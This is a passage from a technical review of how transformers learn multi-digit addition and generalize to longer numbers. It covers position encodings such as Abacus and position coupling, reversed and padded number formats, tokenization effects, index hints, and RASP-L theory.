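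Zhou and colleagues then trained fifteen models, one for each combination of three sets of starting weights and five orderings of the training data. Accuracy on long sums changed with the ordering even when the starting weights were the same, although some starting weights did well with most orderings. Accuracy also fluctuated during a single training run. Stronger weight decay, which keeps weights small, made success slightly more likely. Models with 268 million weights were no more consistent than those with 25 million, and with FIRE and NoPE they did worse after training on 40 digits. A model with only 5 million weights reached 80% accuracy at 100 digits.

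All ten models looked equally good on short sums, so a developer has to test them on long sums to identify the good runs and discard the failures. This is easy for addition, but needing such tests makes length generalization much less useful in fields where long problems with known answers are scarce. The variation between runs also makes single-run comparisons between encodings unreliable.

### Numbering digits by place value

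Two groups independently found a more direct solution in 2024, which is to give digits of equal place value the same position number.

McLeish and colleagues call their version Abacus Embeddings. They write every number in reverse and count positions from its first digit. In 853+764=528, which is 358+467=825 with each number reversed, the units digits 8, 7 and 5 all receive position 1, the tens digits 2 and the hundreds digits 3. The plus and equals signs receive 0. Each position has its own learned vector, which the model adds to the digit's vector. The model then finds the digits of a column by matching their position vectors, regardless of how long the numbers are.

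The vectors for high positions still need training, so during training the count starts at a random number between 1 and some maximum k, usually 100. If it starts at 40, the units digits all receive 40 and the tens digits 41. At test time the count starts at 1. The choice of k limits how far a model can extrapolate. With k = 101 and twenty-digit operands, whose sums may have 21 digits, the highest position in training is 121. Two 120-digit numbers can have a 121-digit sum, so adding them can require every trained vector.

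McLeish and colleagues trained five such models on operands of up to 20 digits, and all five scored at least 95% up to 120 digits. These models pass their input through the same eight layers twice, which improved accuracy. On sums longer than those in training, with operands of at most 100 digits, accuracy was 92.9% for standard models with Abacus and 99.1% for the best variant. They report averages over three runs for most experiments, so those results don't depend on choosing a lucky seed.

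Cho and colleagues' method, position coupling, differs from Abacus mainly in format. It leaves the operands in their normal order, reverses the answer and pads numbers with zeros to a standard length. The example becomes 358+467=5280, where the final 0 is padding. If the count starts at 6, the digits of each operand get positions 6, 7 and 8, and those of the answer get 8, 7, 6 and 5. The units digits 8, 7 and 5 share position 8. The plus and equals signs both get 9. As with Abacus, the starting number is random during training.

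Cho and colleagues prove that, with this numbering, a one-layer model with two attention heads (separate attention calculations that run side by side) can add numbers of up to 2^⌊(d−17)/2⌋ − 2 digits, where d is the size of each token's vector. A vector of 37 entries is enough for 1,022 digits. One head finds the two digits of the current column. The other determines the carry from the previous column, including the answer digit already written there. If the previous column's two digits add to 9, an answer digit of 0 means that the column received a carry and passes one on, while a 9 means that it did neither. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, but they also found closely similar attention patterns in a small model trained on examples.

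The table compares the longest sums that models could add after training on operands of different lengths.

| Longest operands in training | FIRE recipe (Zhou and colleagues) | Position coupling (Cho and colleagues) | Abacus (McLeish and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 10 | 70 | – |
| 20 digits | 25 | 135 | 120 |
| 30 digits | 45 | 200 | – |
| 40 digits | 100 | 200 | – |

The FIRE figures come from the best run, while those for position coupling require a median accuracy above 95% over eight runs. This favours FIRE, but position coupling still works on much longer numbers. On the other hand, Cho and colleagues used loss on 200-digit sums to choose which version of each model to keep, although the models never trained on those sums. The 200-digit limit comes from the number of position vectors. In a further experiment, a model trained on operands of up to 160 digits did well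 on operands of up to 500 digits.

Both methods can work alongside the encodings that language models use. Cho and colleagues applied RoPE's rotations to their shared position numbers in a twelve-layer model trained on up to 40 digits. It generalized to 100 digits, whereas ordinary RoPE failed on sums any longer than those in training. McLeish and colleagues also found that adding Abacus to RoPE or FIRE improved accuracy on long sums. These models were all trained from scratch, and changing the encoding of a pretrained model is a separate problem.

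### Finding the numbers in ordinary text

Outside arithmetic datasets, a sum may appear anywhere in a sentence. Shen and colleagues tested what this does to from-scratch models by training them on short dialogues in which a student asks a teacher to add two numbers. The dialogues contained many sums of two or three digits but few of four or five. Some models also trained on bare sums, which included plenty of the longer ones. The test was whether the models could use what they had learned from bare sums in a dialogue. Accuracy on five-digit sums in dialogue was as follows:

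| Positional encoding | Dialogues only | Dialogues and bare sums | Dialogues and randomly spaced sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 13% | 12% | 82% |
| None | 11% | 99% | 99% |
| Random tags | 7% | 86% | 91% |

The model with absolute positions learned to add bare five-digit numbers with 98% accuracy, but this didn't help it with the same kind of sum in a sentence. Removing the encoding fixed the sums in dialogues but lowered accuracy on bare sums to 20% at two digits and 1% at five. Random tags worked well in both settings. The experiment shows that a model's arithmetic can depend on the layout of the text as well as the length of the numbers, though it doesn't test length generalization, because the training data contained five-digit sums.

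Place-value numbering would avoid this dependence on layout if labels marked where the numbers are. The program that generates an arithmetic dataset can label which tokens are digits, which number each digit belongs to and which numbers to add. General text has no such labels. For example, "In 2024 the clinic at 358 Main Street treated 467 patients" contains three numbers but no sum. FIRE, randomized positions and NoPE need no labels, so they could apply to this sentence unchanged. But the FIRE recipe succeeded only with index hints, which someone has to write into the text.

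Abacus requires less information about the input than position coupling, because it has to locate each number but not determine whether the numbers will be added. McLeish and colleagues argue that this is feasible in a general model. If the tokenizer gives every digit its own token, one pass through the text can find and number all the digits with less computation than attention requires, and simple text-matching rules can reverse the numbers in the input and output. Single-digit tokens and reversal are both substantial requirements. Llama-3 and GPT-4 group digits in threes, so a single token covers three place values. Reversal is essential because Abacus counts from the start of each number, and in normal order it would match the 3 of 358 with the 4 of 49. A simple rule for finding numbers could also fail on 12,500, where the comma might restart the count.

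McLeish and colleagues expect that combining Abacus with a relative encoding could be powerful in large general models. But they tested no natural-language tasks, and they say that testing this idea would take a larger study with both text and numbers.

Cho and colleagues limit their claims to tasks whose structure is known in advance, and leave to future work a method for discovering which tokens belong together in ordinary language. Their follow-up, *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024), still relies on position numbers designed by hand. The task is to add many numbers at once, so place value alone no longer identifies the right digit. Each digit therefore gets a second position number that shows which operand it belongs to, and the model writes out running totals. After training on up to ten numbers of up to ten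 digits, the model had a median accuracy of at least 90% when adding as many as 30 numbers of as many as 30 digits. Models that used the same running totals with NoPE or FIRE failed completely on thirteen numbers of thirteen digits.

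## Reversed digits, padding and tokenization

Changing how a sum is written is much easier than changing a positional encoding. A few lines of code can reformat every example in a training set, and a user can reformat the sum in a prompt. Researchers have tried writing the answer's digits in reverse order, padding numbers with zeros, stating how many digits a number has, and changing how the tokenizer groups digits.

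Changing the number format can make a model learn from fewer examples or make fewer mistakes on sums of the lengths it trained on. It can also produce length generalization, but most published gains are in accuracy at trained lengths.

### Reversing the answer

When a model writes the units digit first, each digit of the answer depends on only one column and one carry. Lee and colleagues measured how much this helps by training NanoGPT from scratch on sums of numbers with up to three digits. They balanced the data so that sums with zero, one, two and three carries were about equally common. After training on 10,000 examples, the model got about 87% of new sums right in the ordinary format and 99.97% with the answers reversed. With reversed answers, it went from being unable to add to adding almost perfectly somewhere between 1,000 and 4,000 examples.

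They also trained models to write out their working. Models reached 100% accuracy with 2,000 examples of a short version, which gave the digit and carry for each column, or 1,000 examples of a long version, which spelled out every step. A reversed sum takes 15 tokens, compared with 64 for the short working and 281 for the long. Reversal therefore needs the most examples, about 4,000, but the fewest tokens, with a total of about 60,000 compared with 128,000 for the short working and 281,000 for the long.

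Some of the improvement comes from the dollar signs that the reversed format puts at each end of the sum. When Lee and colleagues added dollar signs to ordinary sums, accuracy rose from 88.2% to 97.8%, which is most of the apparent gain from reversal at 10,000 examples. Reversed sums still did better than ordinary sums with dollar signs, and the model needed fewer examples to learn them.

Another experiment supports the idea that the reversed model works column by column. Lee and colleagues replaced the first two digits of a three-digit answer with random wrong ones and had the model predict the last digit. The reversed model was right 81% of the time and never off by more than one, as we would expect if it added the correct column but sometimes got the carry wrong. The model trained on ordinary sums was right only 50% of the time and often off by more than one.

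However, the reversed model doesn't apply one rule to every column. Lee and colleagues removed the digit 5 from the units column of the training sums but left it in the tens and hundreds. A model with a single rule for all columns could learn to add 5 from the other columns, so its accuracy wouldn't drop. The reversed model correctly answered only 66% of sums with a 5 in the units column. That is far more than it would have managed if it had learned nothing about 5 from the other columns, but much of what it learned was still tied to a particular column.

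Reversal also seems to help less when there are more numbers to add. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) trained small models on sums of four numbers below 1,000, again with the answer reversed. The models learned the thousands digit first and the units digit last, although they had to write the units digit first. With two relative positional encodings, one of them RoPE, the error on the units digit stayed high throughout training. A likely reason is that a column of four digits with a carry of up to 3 has 40,000 cases, compared with 200 for a column of two digits. A rough estimate of the total is also often enough to get the leading digit right, but it doesn't help with the units digit. The units digit depends on only one column whether two numbers are added or four, but that doesn't guarantee it will be easy to learn.

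### Zero padding and digit counts

Zero padding gives every number in a problem a fixed width. In 112 + 29 = 141, the first digit of 112 is in the hundreds column and the first digit of 29 is in the tens column. Writing the sum as 112 + 029 = 0141 puts digits of equal place value the same distance apart in every example. Padding the answer also helps because its first digit is then always in the thousands column and is either 0 or 1. The first digit of an unpadded answer may be in the hundreds or the thousands column, depending on whether there is a final carry.

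In Lee and colleagues' experiments, padding raised NanoGPT's accuracy on ordinary three-digit sums from 88.2% to 97.7%, almost exactly the same gain as dollar signs gave. Dollar signs mark where a sum begins and ends but don't align its digits. Padding may therefore have helped these models more by showing where each number starts than by aligning the digits, though the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

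*NumeroLogic* (Schwartz, Choshen and colleagues, 2024) gives the model each number's length by putting the digit count in front, so that 42 becomes 2:42, with further markers at the start and end. A decoder reads from left to right, so without the count, the 4 in 42 could stand for 4, 40 or 4,000 when the decoder reaches it. The count fixes the digit's place value in advance. When the model writes an answer, it also has to generate the digit count before the digits, which Schwartz and colleagues compare to a small chain of thought.

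They trained NanoGPT from scratch on five kinds of calculation at once, with 10,000 examples of most kinds. With digit counts, accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 88.4% to almost 100%, and on three-digit subtraction from 73.8% to 97.2%. They then tried adding the counts to only some of the numbers in addition:

| Where the digit counts appear | Accuracy on three-digit addition |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 88.4% |
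| Answer only | 89.3% |
| Operands only | 98.1% |
| Operands and answer | 99.8% |

These figures show that the counts on the operands matter much more than the count on the answer, contrary to one passage in the paper. The benefit therefore comes mainly from reading the problem correctly, and very little from planning the length of the answer. The start and end markers may also account for some of the benefit, since Lee and colleagues gained nearly ten points on a similar task by adding two dollar signs.

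### Sums longer than the training examples

None of the results so far involve numbers longer than those in training. When Lee and colleagues tested longer numbers, their models failed every time. NanoGPT could not add eight-digit numbers after training on ordinary sums of up to seven digits. A model trained on reversed sums of one-digit and three-digit numbers failed on both two-digit and four-digit sums. Two-digit sums are shorter than many of those it had trained on, so unfamiliar long inputs are not the only problem. The model seems to have learned a separate layout for each length.

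Writing out the steps didn't help either. A model trained on fully worked addition problems of up to three digits treated 8465 as a three-digit number and left out the 5. In one test, Lee and colleagues supplied all the correct steps for 8465 + 3541, so the model only had to copy out the result, 12006, but it wrote 1206.

Reversal made it easier to learn a new length from examples of that length. Lee and colleagues trained a model that could already add numbers of a given length on numbers one digit longer, along with shorter sums. With the reversed format, the model needed between 1,000 and 5,000 examples of the new length, regardless of the starting length. With the ordinary format, it needed more examples for each added digit. When trained only on four-digit sums, a model using the ordinary format completely lost its ability to add shorter numbers, while one using the reversed format kept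 some of it. These advantages are useful to anyone who can generate examples at every length they need, but they don't show that the model can add numbers longer than those it was trained on.

The failure makes sense because reversal simplifies the calculation but doesn't help the model locate the digits, and neither do NanoGPT's absolute position vectors. Padding aligns the digits only within a fixed width, so a longer sum needs a wider format. Shintani's models, which were trained on padded sums, failed when given an extra zero. Digit counts have a similar weakness, since a model trained on numbers of up to five digits has never used the count for a six-digit number. Schwartz and colleagues report no tests on numbers longer than those in training.

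Reversal is nevertheless part of the most successful recipes for small models, including those built on FIRE, Abacus and position coupling. The position encoding or index hints help the model find the right column, and reversal makes that column easy to add.

### Fine-tuning GPT-3 and Llama 2

A pretrained model has already been trained on many numbers written in the usual order. Reversing the digits could still simplify the calculation, but the model would have to switch from a format it has already learned. Lee and colleagues first tested for this effect in small models. They trained NanoGPT on three-digit sums and then on four-digit sums, either keeping or changing the format, and found that it learned fastest when the format stayed the same.

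They then turned to larger models. Fine-tuning a pretrained GPT-2 on addition worked better than training the same network from scratch, particularly with spaces between the digits so that the tokenizer treated them consistently. These experiments compared tokenization and starting weights. The evidence on reversal comes from three versions of GPT-3, called Ada, Curie and Davinci, which they fine-tuned on 1,000 examples in each format and tested on 1,000 new problems:

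| Model | Addition: ordinary | Addition: reversed | Addition: full working | Subtraction: ordinary | Subtraction: reversed | Subtraction: full working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davinci | 34% | 80.9% | 99.5% | 84.8% | 66.0% | 99.5% |
| Curie | 1.4% | 12.3% | 99.7% | 24.1% | 6% | 92.5% |
| Ada | 0.3% | 6.3% | 99.8% | 3.7% | 2.6% | 81.5% |

Reversing the digits more than doubled Davinci's accuracy on addition and helped the two weaker models, but it made all three worse at subtraction. In their summary, Lee and colleagues mention only that reversed formats can interfere with what a pretrained model has learned, which their results support for subtraction but contradict for addition.

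Reversal may help less in subtraction because one column and one carry aren't enough to determine a digit. The units digit of 128 − 367 = −239 is 9, but subtracting the units column gives 8 − 7 = 1. The model has to know which number is larger before it can write the units digit, and that depends on the leading digits. This can't fully explain Davinci's penalty, because reversal improved subtraction in NanoGPT models trained from scratch. Interference from pretraining is a plausible cause of the difference. Davinci was already good at ordinary subtraction after fine-tuning, so it had more accuracy to lose from an unfamiliar format than it did in addition. The experiment used only one small training set, so it can't show whether more examples would have removed the penalty.

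Digit counts caused no such loss, but they improved accuracy less than in small models. Schwartz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 with 7 billion weights on 300,000 equations for each of several tasks. Accuracy on five-digit addition was already 99.86% without digit counts and rose to 100% with them, while three-digit multiplication rose from 34.2% to 35.3%. The gains were larger for numbers with decimal points, where the counts give the number of digits on each side of the point. Five-digit addition rose from 91.4% to 94.4%, and three-digit multiplication from 24.7% to 31.0%.

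Schwartz and colleagues also tested whether the extra tokens helped only by giving the model more steps of computation. On three-digit multiplication with decimals, replacing the counts and markers with blank spaces gave 24.4% accuracy, no better than the ordinary format. Putting the same number of spaces in random places, as Shen and colleagues had suggested, gave 27.8%. The information in the counts therefore matters in the pretrained model.

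A simple text-matching rule can also apply the format to general text by finding each number and counting its digits. Schwartz and colleagues continued Llama 2's pretraining on web pages with digit counts added. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, rose by about half a point, while the same training with ordinary numbers brought no improvement. Adding digit counts therefore doesn't seem to harm the model's other abilities, at least on this test.

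GPT-3 and Llama 2 are old models, and these experiments tested them only on the lengths used in fine-tuning. The results show that a new format can still raise accuracy after pretraining, but not that it makes a pretrained model extrapolate to longer lengths.

### Grouping digits from the right

According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models, like Llama 2, use one token per digit, while OpenAI's recent open models, like GPT-4, have tokens of up to three digits. When a tokenizer groups digits from the left, place value is hard to determine. *IGC* (2025) explains that with Llama 3.1, one can't tell which token holds a given place, such as the hundreds, without knowing the length of the whole number.

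A user can't change a commercial model's tokenizer but can change where it splits a number by adding commas, as Singh and Strouse (2024) did in *Tokenization counts*. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split 8302080 into 830, 208 and 0. Written as 8,302,080, it becomes 8, 302 and 080, with the commas as separate tokens. The commas group the digits from the right, so the same place values are always grouped together.

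Singh and Strouse tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 90 random sums of numbers with seven to nine digits, each preceded by eight solved examples in the same format. Writing the numbers with commas raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. With only one solved example, commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 68.5% to 95.6%.

The way commas group the digits is the best explanation for the improvement. Familiarity with commas from ordinary text doesn't explain it, because other separators, such as the number sign in 8#302#080, worked about as well. The extra tokens don't explain it either, because separators that kept the left-to-right groups didn't help and often made results worse.

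The errors support the same conclusion. In a larger set of problems, GPT-3.5 was nearly as accurate without commas as with them when the answer had as many digits as the longer operand. When a final carry made the answer longer, accuracy without commas fell to 8.25%. Nearly all the wrong answers had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong.

Consider the sum 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. Without commas, the tokenizer splits the operands into 830, 208, 0 and 352, 945, 6, and the answer into 118, 315, 36. The fourth digit of the answer, the 3 that begins 315, comes from the last digits of 830 and 352, plus a carry. Those digits are in the first token of each operand, but their sum belongs in the second token of the answer. The final carry causes this mismatch by shifting the answer's groups one place relative to the operands' groups, and the model fails on the first digit that crosses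 a token boundary. Commas prevent the shift by keeping the groups aligned.

The number of carries in a sum made no clear difference. Most of the few remaining errors, with or without commas, were digits off by one at the end of a token, where the carry has to come from the next token. They resemble the close carry errors that Bie and colleagues later found in newer models.

GPT-3.5 could also regroup the digits itself. When the solved examples showed it how to repeat the problem with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the problem already had commas. Using commas only in the answer was much less effective, so the operands had to be regrouped too. The effect of grouping was weaker in a later version of GPT-4 but stronger again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse assume is a smaller model. They suggest that larger models are better at overcoming an awkward grouping. Digit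 grouping may still matter in more recent models, since GPT-5 adds more accurately when the operand length is a multiple of three. But a final carry shifts the answer's groups at every operand length, so misaligned answers alone don't explain that pattern.

The number of digits in each token matters, as well as where the groups start. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained small models from scratch on reversed three-digit sums. The models used one token per digit, one token per whole number, or either combination of the two, with one scheme for the operands and the other for the answer. Models that wrote the answer one digit at a time learned quickly and reliably, while those that wrote it as one token often failed to learn the task properly, even when they read the operands digit by digit.

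A model that writes 578 as a single token has to work out all three digits and the carries between them in one step, so reversing the digits can't help within that step. Baeumel and colleagues looked for the answer's digits in models' internal activity just before the first output. They could find all three digits in models that wrote whole numbers, but only the units digit in models that wrote one digit at a time.

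Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the output tokens determine how hard the task is, and that the input tokens matter little. This fairly describes how reliably the models learned, but the results from the five best models in each group fit it less well. Models that read single digits and wrote whole numbers averaged 98.9%, about the same as the 98.6% for models that read whole numbers and wrote single digits, while models that used whole numbers for both averaged only 85.3%. Singh and Strouse's results also show that input grouping can matter a great deal when it misaligns the operands' tokens with the answer's. That problem couldn't arise in Baeumel and colleagues' experiment, because every number fitted into one token.

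Tokenization therefore affects how much other format changes help pretrained models. When the answer is written units first, a model with single-digit tokens can work through one column at a time in simple steps, but a model with three-digit tokens still has to resolve up to three columns at once. Differences in tokenization can also make comparisons between models misleading. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning and found that only about 10% reported how the models they tested split numbers into tokens.

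Regrouping by prompt gave the largest gain without any training, but the gain was in accuracy at seven to nine digits. OpenAI hasn't published the lengths of the sums in its training data, so Singh and Strouse's results can't show whether the models extrapolated. There is good evidence that these formats improve accuracy at fixed lengths. Reversal, padding and digit counts helped small models, and reversal (for addition), digit counts and right-to-left grouping helped pretrained ones. The evidence for extrapolation is limited to small models that combine reversal with a way to find the right column. Testing whether the same combination works after pretraining requires experiments that fix the longest length in the fine-tuning data and test beyond it, as later work with Llama 3.1 and SmolLM does.

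## Index hints and the theory that suggested them

Index hints help a model find the right column by putting a marker before every digit to show its place value. For example, 576 + 361 = 937 becomes 675+163=739 when every number is reversed. With letters as markers, it becomes

a6b7c5+a1b6c3=a7b3c9

The letter a marks the units, b the tens and c the hundreds. After writing the c in the answer, the model can find the two earlier c's and read the digits that follow them, 5 and 3. These add to 8, and the tens column (7 + 6 = 13) passes on a carry, so the next digit is 9. The same lookup works in a twenty-digit sum, because the model doesn't have to count how far apart the digits are.

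Hints give the model the same information as Abacus or position coupling, but in the text instead of the positional encoding. They lengthen this sum from 11 tokens to 20, and the model has to write the letters in the answer as well as the digits. As with Abacus, each training sum can start at a random point in the sequence of markers, so that the later markers get trained too.

### Programs that a transformer can run

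Earlier researchers had found that position markers could help, and Zhou and colleagues offered a general explanation of why in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023). They asked which algorithms a transformer can carry out at every length with a single set of weights, and wrote those algorithms in a version of RASP, a programming language whose operations match those of a transformer.

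A RASP program takes a sequence and returns one of the same length. It can apply a function to each token separately, or compare each token with the earlier ones and combine the values of those that match, as attention does. It has no loops or branches, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and can't repeat a step as often as a longer input requires. Each line of the program corresponds to at most one layer.

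RASP-L, the "learnable" version, adds restrictions. Ordinary values must be small integers. A program may check which of two positions comes first, or move to the next or previous position, but may not add positions together or divide them by two. Zhou and colleagues exclude such calculations because position vectors that support them on sequences of 20 tokens need not support them on sequences of 50.

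Their conjecture is that a transformer trained until it is nearly perfect on its training distribution will probably generalize in length if three conditions hold:

1. A single transformer can solve the task at every length.
2. A short RASP-L program describes that solution.
3. The training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fits them but fails on other problems.

The conjecture predicts behaviour only. It doesn't claim that the trained weights resemble the program.

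Copying shows how the restriction on positions matters. If every token in a string is different, a model can copy the string by finding the token it just wrote in the original and writing the one that follows it. Attention heads that do this are called induction heads, and researchers have found them in many language models. Zhou and colleagues' models perfectly copied strings of 50 different tokens after training on strings of up to 40. When the strings contained only two different tokens, the same token appeared in many places, so a model had to keep track of exact positions. The models then failed on strings longer than those in training.

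### Why addition needs a long program

Numbers resemble the second kind of string, since any number with more than ten digits must repeat a digit. A program for plain addition therefore can't find a digit by its value. It has to find where the second number begins and count along from there, which is the kind of position arithmetic that RASP-L forbids. It also has to handle carries, which move in the opposite direction to the output.

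Hints remove the first obstacle by turning the search for a digit into the same lookup used to copy unique tokens. Reversing the answer makes the second obstacle much smaller. Zhou and colleagues reversed only the answer, so 54 + 37 = 91 became a5b4+a3b7>b1a9. Their program first adds each pair of digits with matching hints. Then, at each step of the answer, it uses three lines to work out the carry from the previous column's digits and the answer digit just written.

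With hints and the answer in ordinary order, a RASP-L program still exists, but those three lines become ten. The program has to find where every carry will end before it writes the first digit. It does this by counting, from the left, the columns that don't add to 9. Take 44445 + 55556, padded with a leading zero. The columns add to 0, 9, 9, 9, 9 and 11, so the running count is 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2. The units column has a count of 2, so its carry travels to the first column with a count of 1, which is the leading zero, and the answer begins with 1.

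By this measure, reversed addition with hints is the easiest version, ordinary addition with hints is harder, and addition without hints is out of reach. Zhou and colleagues tested the ranking with six-layer models trained from scratch, using learned absolute positions and twenty runs per setting. Without hints, accuracy was no better than chance on sums five or more tokens longer than those in training. The results with hints on 50-digit sums depended on the carries:

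| Answer order | Random sums | Longest possible carries | Longest possible carries, after training on more long carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Strong generalization | None | Strong generalization |
| Reversed | Strong generalization | Most runs perfect after training on more than 40 digits | Strong generalization |

The ordinary-order results are the best evidence for the third condition. Long carries are rare in random sums, so a program that looks only a few columns ahead fits almost all the training data and does well on random test sums. It fails when a carry crosses all 50 digits. For the last column of the table, Zhou and colleagues drew carry-chain lengths uniformly from zero to the length of the number, so the shortcut failed during training. The models then learned to handle long carries in ordinary order as well.

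The gain in length was modest, from just over 40 digits to 50, an increase of less than a quarter. Rotary encoding (RoPE) did worse than learned positions, which is discouraging for language models that use it. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues extended the gain by combining hints with FIRE and randomized positions, but only the best runs generalized from 40 digits to 100.

The conjecture also has a weakness as a theory, because Zhou and colleagues classed a task as hard when they couldn't write a short program for it, even though one might exist. They also say they can't predict how far a model will generalize.

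RASP-L's rules suggest that multiplication is harder than addition, and that matching hints won't be enough to overcome the difficulty. The hundreds digit of a product depends on hundreds times units, tens times tens and units times hundreds, plus carries. To find every pair of digits that contributes to the hundreds, the program has to add positions. Matching letters identify digits with the same place value, but most of these pairs combine digits with different place values. The carry can also be much larger than 1, so the program can no longer work it out from the previous answer digit.

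### A theorem about an idealized learner

A formal version of the conjecture came from Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. They replace ordinary training with an idealized learner. For each maximum length n, the learner sees the correct output for every input of length up to n/2. Among all the transformers that reproduce those outputs, it picks one, Tₙ, whose complexity R is within 1/n of the lowest possible:

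R(Tₙ) ≤ 1/n + inf R(T)

Here "inf" is the greatest lower bound over all the transformers T that fit. The complexity R increases with the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision and the size of the weights. It also penalizes attention that depends on position alone, and so discourages the learner from linking distant positions that never occurred together in training.

Huang and colleagues prove that this learner generalizes if one fixed, transformer-like object can compute the task at every length and meets two conditions on its use of position. Its position vectors must repeat after a fixed number of tokens, and any other effect of position on attention must stay within a fixed distance. For large enough n, Tₙ is then correct on all inputs up to length n, twice the length it learned from. Conversely, if the learner generalizes and its complexity stays bounded, such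 an object exists.

The second condition helps explain why plain addition is difficult, since the distance between the two digits of a column grows with the length of the numbers. Huang and colleagues extend C-RASP to show which tasks satisfy the conditions. C-RASP is a more formal relative of RASP-L, and its programs work mainly by counting earlier tokens with some property. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, classify binary addition as a task that C-RASP can't express, and so in effect predict that it will be hard for transformers.

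The theorem gives no bound on how large n has to be, so an experimenter can't use it to determine whether training on 40 digits is enough. It also assumes a finite set of symbols, whereas hints need a new marker for every extra digit. A finite set of markers limits hinted addition to a maximum length, even if that maximum is far beyond the training range.

### Markers in T5 and GPT-3

In *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried position markers on pretrained models. They fine-tuned two small models, T5-base (220 million weights) and DeBERTa-base (140 million), on 1,000 sums of one to five digits, and prompted GPT-3 with four solved examples. They then tested addition on numbers of up to 30 digits.

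They first tested copying, to see whether repeated digits were a problem in themselves. Fine-tuned T5 correctly copied only 78% of five-digit numbers with repeated digits, although five digits was within its training range. Adding markers raised this to 100% and also helped on longer numbers. GPT-3 could copy random numbers of up to 80 digits but did poorly beyond 30 digits when the digits repeated. Zhou and colleagues found the same contrast in models trained from scratch.

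Markers improved T5's results both with and without written-out steps. GPT-3 improved when the examples showed each step in detail, and again when they included markers. Accuracy still fell as the numbers grew. DeBERTa, which handles relative position separately from the content of each token, was almost perfect up to five digits and scored 0% beyond that.

Qian and colleagues' most elaborate format labelled every digit and carry, and repeated each label when the solution used its value. A T5 fine-tuned on this format scored 100% on one to five digits and 0% on six to ten. In a published error, it added the first five columns of 528171 + 650245 correctly, then wrote the result without adding the sixth. In the published examples, the labels run alphabetically from A for the units column, and each step ends with the next column's carry. In a five-digit sum, F therefore appears only on the final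 carry, just before the result. The model seems to have learned to stop adding when it reaches F.

This failure is weak evidence against hints. Zhou and colleagues' models trained on nearly two million sequences, and they needed training numbers of more than 40 digits to add 50-digit numbers reliably with the hardest carries. Many shortcuts, including stopping at F, fit a thousand sums of up to five digits. By the conjecture's third condition, we should expect a model trained on those sums to fail.

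Only one of Qian and colleagues' methods was perfect at every length they tested. In this method, they gave T5 and GPT-3 fifteen examples of up to five digits, with each solution written as a list of actions, such as moving a cursor one digit to the left, checking for the end of the number and calling a function to add the column. The function does the arithmetic and the cursor marks the place, so the model only has to repeat a short cycle of actions and stop at the right time. When they let GPT-3 call functions but made it copy the digits into each call, accuracy fell on longer numbers, so finding and copying the right digits still caused errors even when the model didn't have to add them.

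### Do the predictions hold after pretraining?

Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, tested the theory directly on pretrained models, using copying and retrieval tasks rather than arithmetic. In the retrieval tasks, the model had to return the token next to the first or last occurrence of a given token. The theory predicts that transformers will generalize when copying strings of unique tokens or retrieving from the first occurrence, but not when copying strings with repeated tokens or retrieving from the last.

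With prompting alone, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 70 billion weights did not follow this pattern on strings of 10 to 50 tokens. They copied repeated tokens forwards almost perfectly, which should be hard according to the theory, and did badly at retrieving from the first occurrence, which should be easy. They also did better when the answer lay to the right of the given token than to the left, although direction should make no difference under the theory.

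These results don't test length generalization, because the pretraining data surely contained longer strings. But the predicted weakness did appear in longer copies. Veitsman and colleagues asked the models to copy scrambled Lorem Ipsum paragraphs of about 500 tokens, and errors almost always began at a token that had more than one possible successor in the paragraph.

Veitsman and colleagues then fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights on inputs of up to 100 tokens and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200. This time, accuracy stayed perfect on every task that should generalize under the theory and dropped on all the others, and the difference between left and right largely disappeared. If addition behaves in the same way, index hints should still help after fine-tuning, because they replace a search among repeated digits with a search for a unique marker. But the result comes from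 a single model with absolute position encodings, and they counted only the runs whose training loss reached zero.

Altabaa and colleagues tested addition in binary, without hints. They trained small transformers on input sizes of 8 to 32 and tested them up to 256, using three model sizes and nine positional encodings. They counted a task as solved if a model got at least 90% of the answers completely right. None of the 27 combinations solved binary addition at the longer sizes. Five pretrained language models, given three solved examples and not allowed to reason first, also failed to solve it at size 128. GPT-5 with reasoning solved most of the other tasks up to that size, but not binary addition.

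C-RASP predicted both failures. Across all the tasks, it correctly predicted 13 of 16 length-generalization results for small models and 12 of 17 for pretrained models. Simply predicting that every task is hard would have been right for 10 of the 16 small-model results and 15 of the 17 pretrained ones. C-RASP therefore improved on this simpler prediction for small models but did worse for pretrained models.

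A correct prediction can also have the wrong explanation. In a separate experiment that trained and tested small models on the same input sizes, accuracy on binary addition varied widely between runs and kept improving with more data. Altabaa and colleagues take this as a sign that the difficulty lies in learning rather than in what the network can represent. C-RASP also wrongly predicted that small transformers couldn't learn a single induction lookup, the operation that hints depend on. Its programs count tokens but can't choose which token to attend to based on the current one. In practice, 5 of the 27 combinations learned the lookup and generalized to eight times the training length. RASP-L and the extended C-RASP that Veitsman and colleagues used both allow lookups of unique tokens, so they are better guides to hinted addition.

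### Assumptions that pretraining breaks

The theory distinguishes between what a transformer can represent and what training will find. Pretraining doesn't change what a given architecture can represent, and Cho and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer with suitable position numbers can add very long numbers. The predictions about addition therefore depend mostly on which of the possible solutions training finds, and this is where a pretrained model differs from one trained from scratch.

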